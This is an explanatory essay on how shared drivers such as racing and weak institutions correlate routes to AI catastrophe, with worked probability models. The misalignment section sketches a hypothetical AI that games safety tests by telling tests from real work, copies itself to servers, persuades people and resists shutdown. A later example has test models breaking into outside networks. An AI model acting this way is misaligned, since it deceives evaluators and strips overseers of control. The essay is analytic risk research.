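# Shared causes of AI catastrophe: how racing, speed, opacity and weak institutions make separate routes rise and fall together

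## Four routes to AI catastrophe and the argument from their number

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster that advanced artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. Researchers have described many ways it could happen. AI systems might pursue goals their makers never intended and take control from humans. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, or two states might go to war over who gets the most powerful systems first. People might also hand over so many decisions to machines, one sensible step at a time, that they can no longer take them back. Those who worry about these dangers often argue that, because there are many of them and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one happens must be much higher than the chance of the most likely one alone. How much higher depends on how the dangers are connected.

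### What counts as a catastrophe

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at the death of at least 100 million people, through one event or a set of related events, or something morally comparable. That is a little over 1% of the people now alive, and half the toll that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives for the Black Death. Some of the outcomes people fear need not kill anyone but would still qualify as morally comparable, such as humans permanently losing all say over their future, even if everyone were well fed.

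Much of the literature uses a higher bar. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, writes about existential risk, which means human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from two outcomes that leave people alive, a collapse that destroys the capacity for any viable civilisation and a permanent loss of influence over where civilisation goes. All of these would also count as catastrophes by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, but a nuclear war that killed 300 million people would be a catastrophe without being existential if the survivors rebuilt within a century. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, since people live in scattered places and some of them would adapt. This objection is much weaker when the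 claim is only that a catastrophe will occur, so the lower bar makes every route somewhat easier to believe in.

### The four routes

A route is a kind of causal path from advanced AI to catastrophe. Four routes cover most of what people fear: misalignment, misuse, conflict and erosion.

Misalignment is probably the route that writers discuss most. AI systems come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, and take control from humans. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the behaviour they want, but, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they know little about why the system behaves as it does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose a company builds a system to run its research. The system passes every safety test, partly because it can tell a test from real work.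 After its release, it copies itself to servers around the world and persuades people to help it. By the time the company tries to switch it off, it controls too much for anyone to stop it. The system need not be conscious or hate anybody to do this, because its reason for acting is that people are in the way of its goal.

On the misuse route, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm or to seize power. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 it released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. A cult with the same aim, and an AI assistant to supply the expertise its members lack, might release a virus deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that some 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens,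 and they expect AI assistance to multiply that number many times over. People could also seize power using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider someone who uses an AGI to subjugate everyone else, a danger that remains even if the system is obedient.

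In the conflict route, rivalry between states or other actors with powerful AI ends in catastrophic war. Each side fears that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. For example, Chinese intelligence might find that the leading American systems are redesigning themselves and improving every week. Beijing might then strike the data centres before it is too late, and Washington might retaliate, starting a war between two nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. But they point out that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain ground. They also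 note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a war could start more easily if the two countries were also racing for AI.

In erosion, which many writers call gradual disempowerment, humans gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose influence for good. It involves no malicious actor and perhaps no single disastrous event. A firm lets AI systems handle its purchasing, then its hiring, then its strategy, because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster. Ministries and armies follow for similar reasons. A generation later, no vote or strike makes much difference to what happens, and nobody remembers how to run things otherwise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the early part of this process as a gradual loss of human agency and critical judgment as societies delegate more of their decisions.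 Delegation alone is not a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add the condition that people must have lost every realistic means of reversing it, which is a much stronger claim than that people will come to rely on AI.

Other papers divide the risks differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that discussions of extinction usually focus on two pathways, one covering accidents and misuse and the other covering misaligned goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Hendrycks and colleagues have four, but one of theirs is the "AI race", which is better thought of as a condition that makes several kinds of disaster more likely than as a separate disaster. The number of routes therefore depends partly on how they are grouped. Splitting misuse into bioterrorism and coups, for example, would turn four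 routes into five. An argument that rests on the number of routes needs some safeguard against this, because splitting a route in two does not make the world more dangerous.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Routes can also differ in how they unfold. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

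The two cases differ in mechanism as well as speed. In the decisive case, a single system causes the trouble by reaching into nearly everything, and it meets no effective resistance as it grows. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local damage, each within its own part of the economy or the state, and the damage becomes dangerous when it combines. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate close to impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into critical infrastructure, mass surveillance has worn away trust in institutions, and automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can no longer coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

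An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that no earlier civilisation was so tightly connected, and points to how quickly the effects of COVID-19 spread from one region to economies worldwide. This shows that a shock can travel far, but it gives less support to the claim that recovery would be impossible, especially since the world recovered from the pandemic. But a collapse on the scale of the 2040 story could easily kill 100 million people, whether or not it was permanent.

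Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list accumulative risk as a separate item. It fits more naturally as a pattern that several routes can follow, alone or together. The 2040 story involves a lot of misuse and ends in war. Erosion is also slow, but it need not end in collapse. Humans could stop being in charge while basic services keep running. A war over AI might last only an afternoon but follow twenty years of worsening relations.

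### The argument from number

The disjunctive case is the argument that the overall risk is high because there are many routes to catastrophe. The name comes from a distinction that EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains briefly. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if several conditions are all met, so it can be no more likely than the least likely condition. The usual example is Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, which has six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely one. A well-known argument by Nate Soares takes this form. The disjunctive case about AI runs roughly as follows.

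1. Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by several routes.
2. Any one of these routes would be enough.
3. Each of them has a probability too large to ignore.
4. The routes rest on different assumptions, so doubts about one leave the others about as likely as before.
5. Therefore catastrophe by at least one route is much more likely than catastrophe by any single route.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their version of this "the many risks argument". They use it against the view that the United States, or any other power, serves its own interests by racing to build AGI first. They list five risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, the accumulating breakdown just described, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do what people ask of them. They call these risks independent, and say that the five hypotheses rest on such different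 assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. The argument works even if a reader accepts only some of the five. A risk also remains after the world has survived it for a while, since the first AGI might be harmless and a later one harmful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also respond to defenders of racing, who tend to say that technical research will make AI systems safe. They reply that a complete solution to alignment would by itself remove only the first of their five risks. It might help with the others, but a well-aligned AGI can still serve a dictator or frighten a rival into war. That seems right, and it would hold even if the five risks were closely connected. Their claim about the overall likelihood of catastrophe, however, depends on what "independent" means.

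A host invites two friends, Anna and Ben, to dinner a hundred times. Each is late on 10 of those evenings, so each has a 10% probability of being late. If Ben is late on 1 of the 10 evenings when Anna is late, the probability that he is late *given that* she is late is also 10%. Two events are independent when, as here, learning whether one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. At least one of the friends is late on 19 of the hundred evenings, which is 10 plus 10, minus 1 because the evening when both are late would otherwise be counted twice.

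The same reasoning applies to the four routes. Suppose, purely for the sake of round numbers, that each has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Adding them up gives 40%, which would be correct only if no two of them could ever happen together. If they are independent, each has a 90% chance of not happening, and the chance that none does is what remains after multiplying:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

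The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.656, or 34.4%. Someone who had considered only misalignment and then accepted three more equally likely routes would have to more than triple their estimate.

The argument from number depends on the routes being independent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Some general objections to AI risk apply to every route at once. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* is a web page that sets out four disaster scenarios with separate arguments for each. It also lists the objections that human extinction should start with a very low probability because it is such a rare event, and that nobody has tested this style of reasoning against experience. A reader persuaded by either will lower all four estimates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that their five hypotheses share the assumption that AI will become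 much more capable. They take this for granted because the people they are arguing against accept it too. That is fair in that debate, but it does not make the risks independent for anyone who is still unsure about the assumption. In the same footnote, they allow that some risks may become less likely as others become more likely.

There is also a tension in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument. They assume throughout that racing makes many of these risks worse, because actors in a hurry give up some safety for speed. Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), likewise warns that rapid development encourages corner-cutting and threatens to cause accidents, misuse or violent conflict. If they are right, racing makes several routes more likely at once. Suppose Anna and Ben took the same train to dinner. Each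 would still be late one evening in ten, but if Anna rang to say that the train had broken down, the host would know that Ben would be late too. What happens to the 34.4% if the four routes have the same causes?

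## What it means for routes to share a cause

A shared driver is a condition that changes the probability of two or more routes. Racing is the usual example, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* traces its effects across three categories of risk. Developers in a hurry release powerful tools before securing them, which helps people who want to misuse them. They leave less time for alignment research and testing, so a system with unintended goals is more likely to reach the public. They also push AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Similarly, financial firms competing on speed adopted algorithmic trading before the markets had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to flash crashes.

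The mechanisms differ, but they all begin with the same hurry, and removing it would lower all three risks. A factor is a driver only if changing it would change the risks in this way. The number of newspaper articles about AI disasters might also rise and fall with the danger from every route, but it is not a driver, because banning the articles would not make anybody safer.

### How a common cause links two events

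The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose the train that Anna and Ben both take to dinner breaks down on 20 evenings out of 100. On those evenings each has a 50% chance of being late, depending on whether they find a taxi, and Anna's luck with taxis doesn't affect Ben's. On the other 80 evenings both arrive on time. Each is still late on 10 evenings, but they are now both late on 5 evenings instead of 1. When Anna is late, the chance that Ben is late too is 50% instead of 10%.

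Now suppose the host hears about the breakdown on the radio before either guest is due. Ben has a 50% chance of being late. Then Anna rings to say that she is stuck, and Ben's chance is still 50%, because her call tells the host nothing new about the train. If the radio reports that the trains are running normally, the host can expect both guests on time. Once the host knows the state of the train, the correlation is gone. Philosophers say that the common cause "screens off" each effect from the other. Writing C for the breakdown, A and B for Anna's and Ben's lateness, and a vertical bar for "given":

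P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. From the two together it follows that, for someone who does not know whether C has happened,

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

The left side is how much more often the two events coincide than they would if they were independent. For the train, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, or four extra evenings in a hundred. The right side is zero if the cause is certain to happen or certain not to, or if it makes no difference to one of the two events. It is negative if the cause makes one event more likely and the other less likely.

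Whether two routes are correlated depends on what a forecaster already knows or holds fixed. If she is unsure how hard companies will race, she should treat misalignment and misuse as correlated because of that uncertainty. If she is certain they will race as hard as they can, racing gives her no reason to treat the two as correlated, but it is just as dangerous, and stopping it would do just as much good.

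Screening off is rarely complete in practice. A breakdown can last ten minutes or three hours. If the host has heard only that there was a breakdown, Anna's lateness suggests that it was a long one, so Ben is more likely to be late too. Similarly, "the companies are racing" can mean anything from mild haste to panic, and a model that treats each driver as simply good or bad will leave out any correlation that remains within those two states.

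### Triggers, assumptions and a forecaster's doubts

Routes can also be connected because one sets off another. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers a cluster of harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, that together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, mainly because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest. A run of attacks exhausts governments and emergency services, much as Covid at its peak left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix things, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. An AI system would need less capability to take over a society in this condition and would risk less by trying.

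Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he allows that interactions can also help. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

When one harm directly makes another more likely, the two stay correlated even when the background conditions are known. Even if a forecaster knew exactly how hard companies were racing and how well anyone understood their systems, a biological attack that crippled governments would still make a takeover more likely. This kind of trigger affects overall risk differently from a common cause, because it makes the outcome worse without raising the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose that misuse has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that misalignment has a 10% chance if misuse does not. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%, or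 19%. It stays at 19% even if a misuse catastrophe would make a takeover almost certain, because the takeover would follow a catastrophe that had already happened.

Most of Bales's harms fall well short of catastrophe, however, and the calculation for these is different. Lost jobs and false news may weaken a government, and a weak government makes several routes more likely, so it is an ordinary shared driver. Bales adds a reason to expect AI itself to weaken governments further.

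All four routes also share an assumption, that AI will become very capable. This connects them only for someone who is unsure whether it will. Suppose someone thinks very capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and gives each route a 20% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each route then has a 10% chance overall. News of an AI takeover would prove that very capable AI had arrived, and would raise this person's estimate for misuse from 10% to 20%. It would not raise the estimate in this way for someone who was certain from the start that very capable AI would arrive, since P(not C) would be zero and so would the right side of the equation. Likewise, every route presupposes that computers exist, but this doesn't make the routes correlated, because nobody doubts it.

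This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum weaken their argument less than it might seem when they concede the shared assumption in a footnote. Both sides of the debate assume that capability will grow, so that growth cannot link the five risks. They could even hold racing fixed, because their paper compares a world in which the great powers race with one in which they don't, and racing doesn't vary within either world, so it can't make the risks correlate there.

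But the same paper suggests another common cause, which is how well governments respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many of their five risks have no purely technical solution. Someone has to keep AGI away from malicious people. The United States and China have to reach an agreement that gives the loser of a race no reason to start a preventive war, and societies have to stop competition from gradually shifting power to machines. All of this requires legislation, negotiation and public debate, which take time and openness. Nobody knows how well governments will manage this, and it affects at least three of the five risks. So even a reader who assumes that AI will become very capable and that states will race should expect these risks to be correlated. They are independent only in the weaker sense that one can reject the assumptions behind one risk and accept those behind another.

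Finally, estimates can move together because of doubts that have nothing to do with the routes themselves. An engineer inspects three bridges in three countries, then begins to suspect that her measuring tape is faulty. If one bridge collapses, she will think the tape was probably wrong and worry more about the other two. Her estimates are correlated, but the bridges have nothing in common, and buying a new tape will not strengthen any of them. Doubts about whether speculative arguments for AI risk are reliable link estimates for different routes in the same way. These doubts affect a forecaster's estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe just as a shared driver does. But a government might be able to reduce the risk by changing a shared driver, and resolving these doubts would not reduce it.

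### Ord's existential risk factors

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) popularised a closely related idea, the existential risk factor. Following Ord, the EA Forum wiki's entry on the term defines it as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls one that decreases that probability a security factor. Ord measures the size of a risk factor by how much of the total risk would disappear without it. He puts the existential risk from all sources over the next hundred years at about one in six, and estimates that something like a tenth of this would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. On these figures, great-power war adds about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, to the total risk, which is more than all natural risks, such as asteroids, put together.

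Ord's tenth is a rough personal estimate, and it depends heavily on how one reads the question. If we *knew* there would be no great-power war for a century, we would also have learned that diplomacy was working and that governments were probably dealing sensibly with other dangers. Part of the tenth may come from those conditions rather than from the absence of war. Preventing war without changing anything else would presumably remove less of the risk.

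The contributions of different factors also cannot be added together. If a disaster requires both a race and a weak regulator, removing either one prevents it, so the whole risk of that disaster counts towards both factors. A factor can also be so broad that it covers almost everything. "Humanity does not take these dangers seriously enough" might account for most of the total risk, but a government would learn very little from it about what to do.

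A risk factor on Ord's definition need not be a shared driver, because it may affect only one route. Cheaper laboratory equipment for making viruses, for example, might increase misuse without affecting the other routes. A shared driver can also leave the total risk about the same. A policy that made misuse less likely and war more likely by the same amount could do this. Its size on Ord's measure would be roughly zero, but uncertainty about whether governments will adopt it would still make the two routes negatively correlated.

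### Where different classifications put racing

Many lists of AI risks contain both disasters and conditions that make disasters more likely, but they separate the two in different ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates four "core risks" from the factors that worsen or reduce them. *Risk Areas*, a web page summarising a Google DeepMind safety report, has four areas and gives each its own "key driver". The lists differ widely in how they treat racing.

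| Classification | Kinds of risk | Where racing appears |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | one of five "risk amplifiers" |
| Barnett and Scher | loss of control, misuse, war, authoritarian lock-in | one of three worsening factors |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | a risk of its own |
| *Risk Areas* | misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | not named; closest to the "incentives, culture, etc." behind structural risks |
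| Sienicki and Sienicki | autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure, competitive deployment | a pathway of its own |

Listing racing as a separate route leads to double counting. For example, a race that ended in a catastrophic war would count once as a race and again as a war.

The amplifiers in *The AI Risk Spectrum* come closest to shared drivers, since they are supposed to operate whatever the particular capability or failure. Besides racing, they are accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Accidents fit awkwardly because an accident is one way for a system to go wrong. In the paper's own example, OpenAI researchers training GPT-2 reversed a plus and a minus sign and produced a model that wrote the most offensive text it could. *Risk Areas* treats such mistakes as a separate kind of risk. The amplifiers also overlap. *The AI Risk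 Spectrum* notes that collective action problems often result from competitive pressure, so counting the five amplifiers as five separate causes would be double-counting, just like splitting one route in two and counting both parts.

*Risk Areas*, by contrast, groups risks by the kind of defence they call for, so the drivers it names are the ones peculiar to each area. The driver of misuse is that the user is an adversary, and the driver of misalignment is that the AI is one. Mistakes happen because the real world is complex. These areas can still share causes. The page recommends monitoring and access restrictions against both hostile users and misaligned systems, so a company that cut its security budget to catch up with a competitor would weaken its defences against both.

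Sienicki and Sienicki make the overlap explicit by writing a formula for each of their four pathways that lists what the danger depends on. Three factors appear in all four formulas: how capable the AI is, how much access it has to the outside world, and how weak the safeguards are. Others, such as the severity of human misuse or the pressure of competition, appear in only one. The formulas are schematic and yield scores rather than probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how to combine them, saying only that they do not assume the pathways are independent. They also observe that competition may weaken safeguards, so it can affect every pathway even though it appears by name in only one formula. They apply the same reasoning to protection. Safeguards that look separate may all fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions, so the number of safeguards is a poor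 guide to safety.

Barnett and Scher argue that the spread of powerful AI to more people raises two risks. More people can misuse it, and more can build advanced systems themselves, which makes a pause harder to arrange and so raises the risk of losing control. But their ratings of four possible futures suggest that risks often don't rise and fall together. They rate loss of control and misuse as high, and war as middling, if governments continue to leave companies mostly alone. If the United States runs a national project to build advanced AI first, loss of control stays high, misuse drops to low because fewer people have access, and war rises to high. All three are low only in the future they favour, in which countries build the means to halt AI development and eventually use them.

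These are the judgments of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt AI development, and other people would fill in the grid differently. In their grid, a halt changes all three risks in the same direction, while choosing between private companies and a national project trades one risk for another.

### Hard cases

Great-power conflict seems to be both a route to catastrophe and a shared driver of other routes. A catastrophic war over AI is one of the four routes. But hostility between great powers also makes the other routes more likely, because governments that expect to fight each other rush their military projects and are reluctant to cooperate against common dangers. Hostility between Washington and Beijing is therefore the shared driver, and the catastrophic war it might lead to is the route. A limited war would fall below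 the threshold for catastrophe but could destroy what cooperation remained, so it would also be a driver. Hostility may have some protective effects too. Rivals that choose different policies are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and fear of attack leads states to invest in defences.

Two conditions can also cause each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons might destroy an enemy's command centres, AI-based intelligence might find its submarines, and automated decisions might leave no time to use the hotline. A state might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert merely because it suspected that a rival could find its submarines. All this could happen without a race for AGI, but a race would increase tension and leave less time to negotiate. Tension, in turn, gives each side another reason to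 race. Reichenbach's scheme doesn't allow a cause to be its own effect, but dating the conditions removes the problem, because tension this year then affects racing next year, which affects tension the year after.

In other cases a common cause links several incidents that all belong to one route. Suppose two rival AI companies hire the same contractor to test their models' hacking skills. The contractor accidentally leaves the test machines connected to the internet, and both models break into the networks of outside businesses. The contractor's mistake makes the two break-ins strongly correlated, but both are early signs of the same route, misalignment, and provide little evidence about the chance of a war or a terrorist attack. A forecaster should account for the contractor when estimating the probability of misalignment, but has no reason to do so again when combining misalignment with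 the other routes. If the open connection also allowed criminals to copy the models, the contractor's carelessness would make misuse more likely too, and would therefore be a shared driver.

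## The chance of at least one catastrophe when routes are correlated

When Anna and Ben take the same unreliable train, at least one of them is late on 15 evenings in a hundred, compared with 19 when their lateness was independent. Each is late as often as before, but they are late on the same evening more often, so fewer evenings have a late guest.

The rule behind both totals is called inclusion-exclusion:

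P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here "A or B" includes the case in which both happen. Let A be misalignment and B misuse, each with a route probability of 10%. The first two terms add up to 20% however the routes are connected. The connection affects only the last term, which is 1% if the routes are independent and 10%, its maximum, if they always occur together.

The formula gets longer quickly as routes are added. For four routes, one adds the four single probabilities, subtracts the probabilities of the six pairs, adds back those of the four triples and subtracts the probability of all four together. If the routes are independent at 10% each, this gives 0.4 − 0.06 + 0.004 − 0.0001 = 0.3439, the same 34.4% as before.

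### The limits for any kind of dependence

We can put limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe from the probability of each route, even if we don't know how the routes are connected. The chance is at least the probability of the most likely route, because a catastrophe by that route is enough, and at most the sum of the route probabilities, because the sum counts every catastrophe at least once. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) recommend these limits to engineers who have no data on how failures are related. They credit the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without further information.

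If each of four routes has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 10% and 40%. It is 10% only if all four always happen together, and 40% only if no two ever do. Neither extreme plausibly describes AI, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that learning that a takeover is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely, which would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the routes were independent, this chance would be 34.4%, so wrongly assuming independence can understate it by at most 5.6 percentage points but overstate it by as much as 24.4.

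Analysts often know the direction of the dependence but not its strength. Ferson and colleagues give the example of machine parts with the same manufacturing and repair history, which might fail together more often than if they were independent but are unlikely to do so less often. For two such events, the chance of at least one lies between the larger of their probabilities and the chance if they were independent. Two positively correlated routes with a 10% chance each therefore give a chance of at least one catastrophe between 10% and 19%.

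Correlation between two events is usually expressed as a number:

r = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × P(not A) × P(B) × P(not B)]

The correlation is 0 if the events are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For Anna and Ben on the train it is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44. When the two probabilities differ, events can be very closely connected and still have a low correlation. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, set out how the highest and lowest possible correlations depend on the two probabilities. If misalignment has a probability of 20% and misuse 2%, for example, the correlation can't exceed 0.29, even if misuse never ends in catastrophe without misalignment doing so too.

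### A driver with two states

The limits leave a wide range, and narrowing it requires a model of why the routes are correlated. In the simplest model, a single shared driver is either good or bad, and the routes are independent once its state is known. The driver might be racing, where the state is bad if companies and governments rush and good if they take their time.

In a moderate version of this model, the driver has a 25% chance of being bad. Each of the four routes has a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe if it is bad and a 2% chance if it is good. Each route probability is still 10%:

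0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.085 + 0.015 = 0.10

The chance that two given routes both end in catastrophe is

0.25 × 0.34² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 0.0289 + 0.0003 = 0.0292

This is nearly three times the 1% that independence would give, and it makes the correlation (0.0292 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.21. The chance that all four routes are avoided is

0.25 × 0.66⁴ + 0.75 × 0.98⁴ = 0.047 + 0.692 = 0.739

So the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26.1%. To get this figure, we have to multiply the four routes' chances of avoiding catastrophe within each state before averaging over the states. Averaging first would give 0.9 for each route, and multiplying those would give a 65.6% chance of no catastrophe, which brings back the 34.4% chance of at least one.

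In a strong version, the driver has only a 10% chance of being bad, but each route then has an 82% chance of catastrophe. If the driver is good, each route has a 2% chance, as before. Each route's overall probability is still 10%, but the correlation between any two routes rises to 0.64 and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 17.0%. A bad driver makes at least one catastrophe practically certain, at 99.9%, so it accounts for 10 of the 17 percentage points. Ferson and colleagues describe the engineering equivalent, in which one cause, such as a fire, can disable every component a system relies on, and the risk of the system failing falls to little more than the risk of the fire.

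These figures are invented, but they show how strong a driver must be to change the total much. In the moderate version, every route is 17 times as likely when the driver is bad as when it is good, and the total is still three-quarters of what it would be under independence. A weaker driver barely changes the total. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be good or bad, and each route has a 5% chance in the good state and a 15% chance in the bad one. The bad state triples the danger from every route, but the correlation is only 0.03 and the total is 33.2%, about one point below the independent figure.

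### What each further route adds

Someone who starts with misalignment and then accepts the other routes one at a time will raise their estimate by less at each step. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| Route | Independent | Moderate driver | Strong driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Third | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Fourth | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
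| At least one | 34.4 | 26.1 | 17.0 |

The last column adds up to 16.9 because of rounding. The order of the routes doesn't matter here because all four are equally likely. If their probabilities differed, the amount credited to each route would depend on its place in the order.

Even the independent column shrinks, because misuse adds to the total only in the 90% of cases where misalignment does not end in catastrophe.

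With a shared driver there is another reason, which is that avoiding one route is evidence that the driver is good. Of the 90% of cases without a misalignment catastrophe in the moderate version, the driver is bad in 0.25 × 0.66, or 16.5%. The chance that it is bad has therefore dropped from 25% to 16.5 / 90, or 18.3%, and the chance of misuse drops with it:

0.183 × 0.34 + 0.817 × 0.02 = 0.079

Misuse has a 7.9% chance in those cases instead of 10%, which gives the 7.1 points in the table (7.9% of 90%). If misuse is avoided too, the chance that the driver is bad falls to 13.1%, and the third route has a 6.2% chance. If all three are avoided, the chance of a bad driver falls to 9.2%, and the fourth route has a 5.0% chance. Avoiding a route is much stronger evidence against a bad driver in the strong version, where avoiding misalignment alone lowers the chance of a bad driver from 10% to 2%.

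Conversely, a misalignment catastrophe in the moderate version would raise the chance that the driver is bad from 25% to 85%, and the chance of misuse from 10% to 29%.

Even with a strong driver, each added route still raises the chance of at least one catastrophe. By the third route, most cases with a bad driver already contain a catastrophe, so most of the increase comes from cases with a good driver. How much a further route adds then depends mainly on how dangerous it is when the driver is good. A route that led to catastrophe only when the driver was bad would add very little at that point, however likely it was overall.

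### Why a shared driver lowers the total

The two-state model is one example of a general result. If every route becomes more likely when a shared driver gets worse, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be higher than it would be for independent routes with the same overall probabilities.

The proof for two routes is short. Suppose the driver can be in any number of states, from calm to panic. Let p(d) be the chance of misalignment when the driver is in state d, and q(d) the chance of misuse. Neither gets smaller as the driver gets worse. Now imagine two worlds whose drivers are in states d and e, each drawn at random and independently of the other. Whichever world has the worse driver has at least as high a chance of misalignment, and at least as high a chance of misuse. The two differences below therefore never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative:

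[p(d) − p(e)] × [q(d) − q(e)] ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives four terms, p(d)q(d) + p(e)q(e) − p(d)q(e) − p(e)q(d). Averaged over all possible pairs of worlds, the first two are each equal to the average of p × q. Since the worlds are independent, the other two are each equal to the average of p times the average of q. Hence

average of (p × q) ≥ (average of p) × (average of q)

The routes are independent once the driver's state is known, so the left side is P(A and B). The right side is P(A) × P(B), which is the chance of both catastrophes if the routes were fully independent. Both therefore happen together at least as often as they would under full independence, and by inclusion-exclusion, the chance of at least one is no higher than it would be in that case.

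Extending this to four routes and several drivers requires a stronger idea than correlation. Esary, Proschan and Walkup developed one at Boeing in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), to estimate how long a machine would keep running if its parts could fail and be repaired. They call a set of quantities "associated" if any two scores calculated from them have a covariance of zero or more, provided that neither score ever falls when one of the quantities rises. Covariance is the numerator in the formula for r, extended from events to quantities. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) extended the theory to quantities with infinitely many possible values.

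Three of their results are enough to analyze the AI routes. The first is that independent quantities are always associated. The second is that if quantities are associated, so are any scores calculated from them that never fall when the quantities rise. We can give each route such a score, 1 if it ends in catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The score depends on the drivers and on bad luck peculiar to that route, such as a terrorist group recruiting a good virologist, and an increase in either never lowers it. So if the drivers are independent of each other, and each route's luck is independent of everything else, the four routes are associated.

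The third result, known as the association inequality, is that when events are associated, the chance that none of them happens is at least the product of their separate chances of not happening. For four associated routes, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe is at least 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so the chance of at least one is at most 34.4%.

The result also holds if the drivers are themselves associated rather than independent, as they might be if racing made institutions weaker. It can fail if one driver tends to improve as another gets worse, or if a driver makes one route more likely and another less likely.

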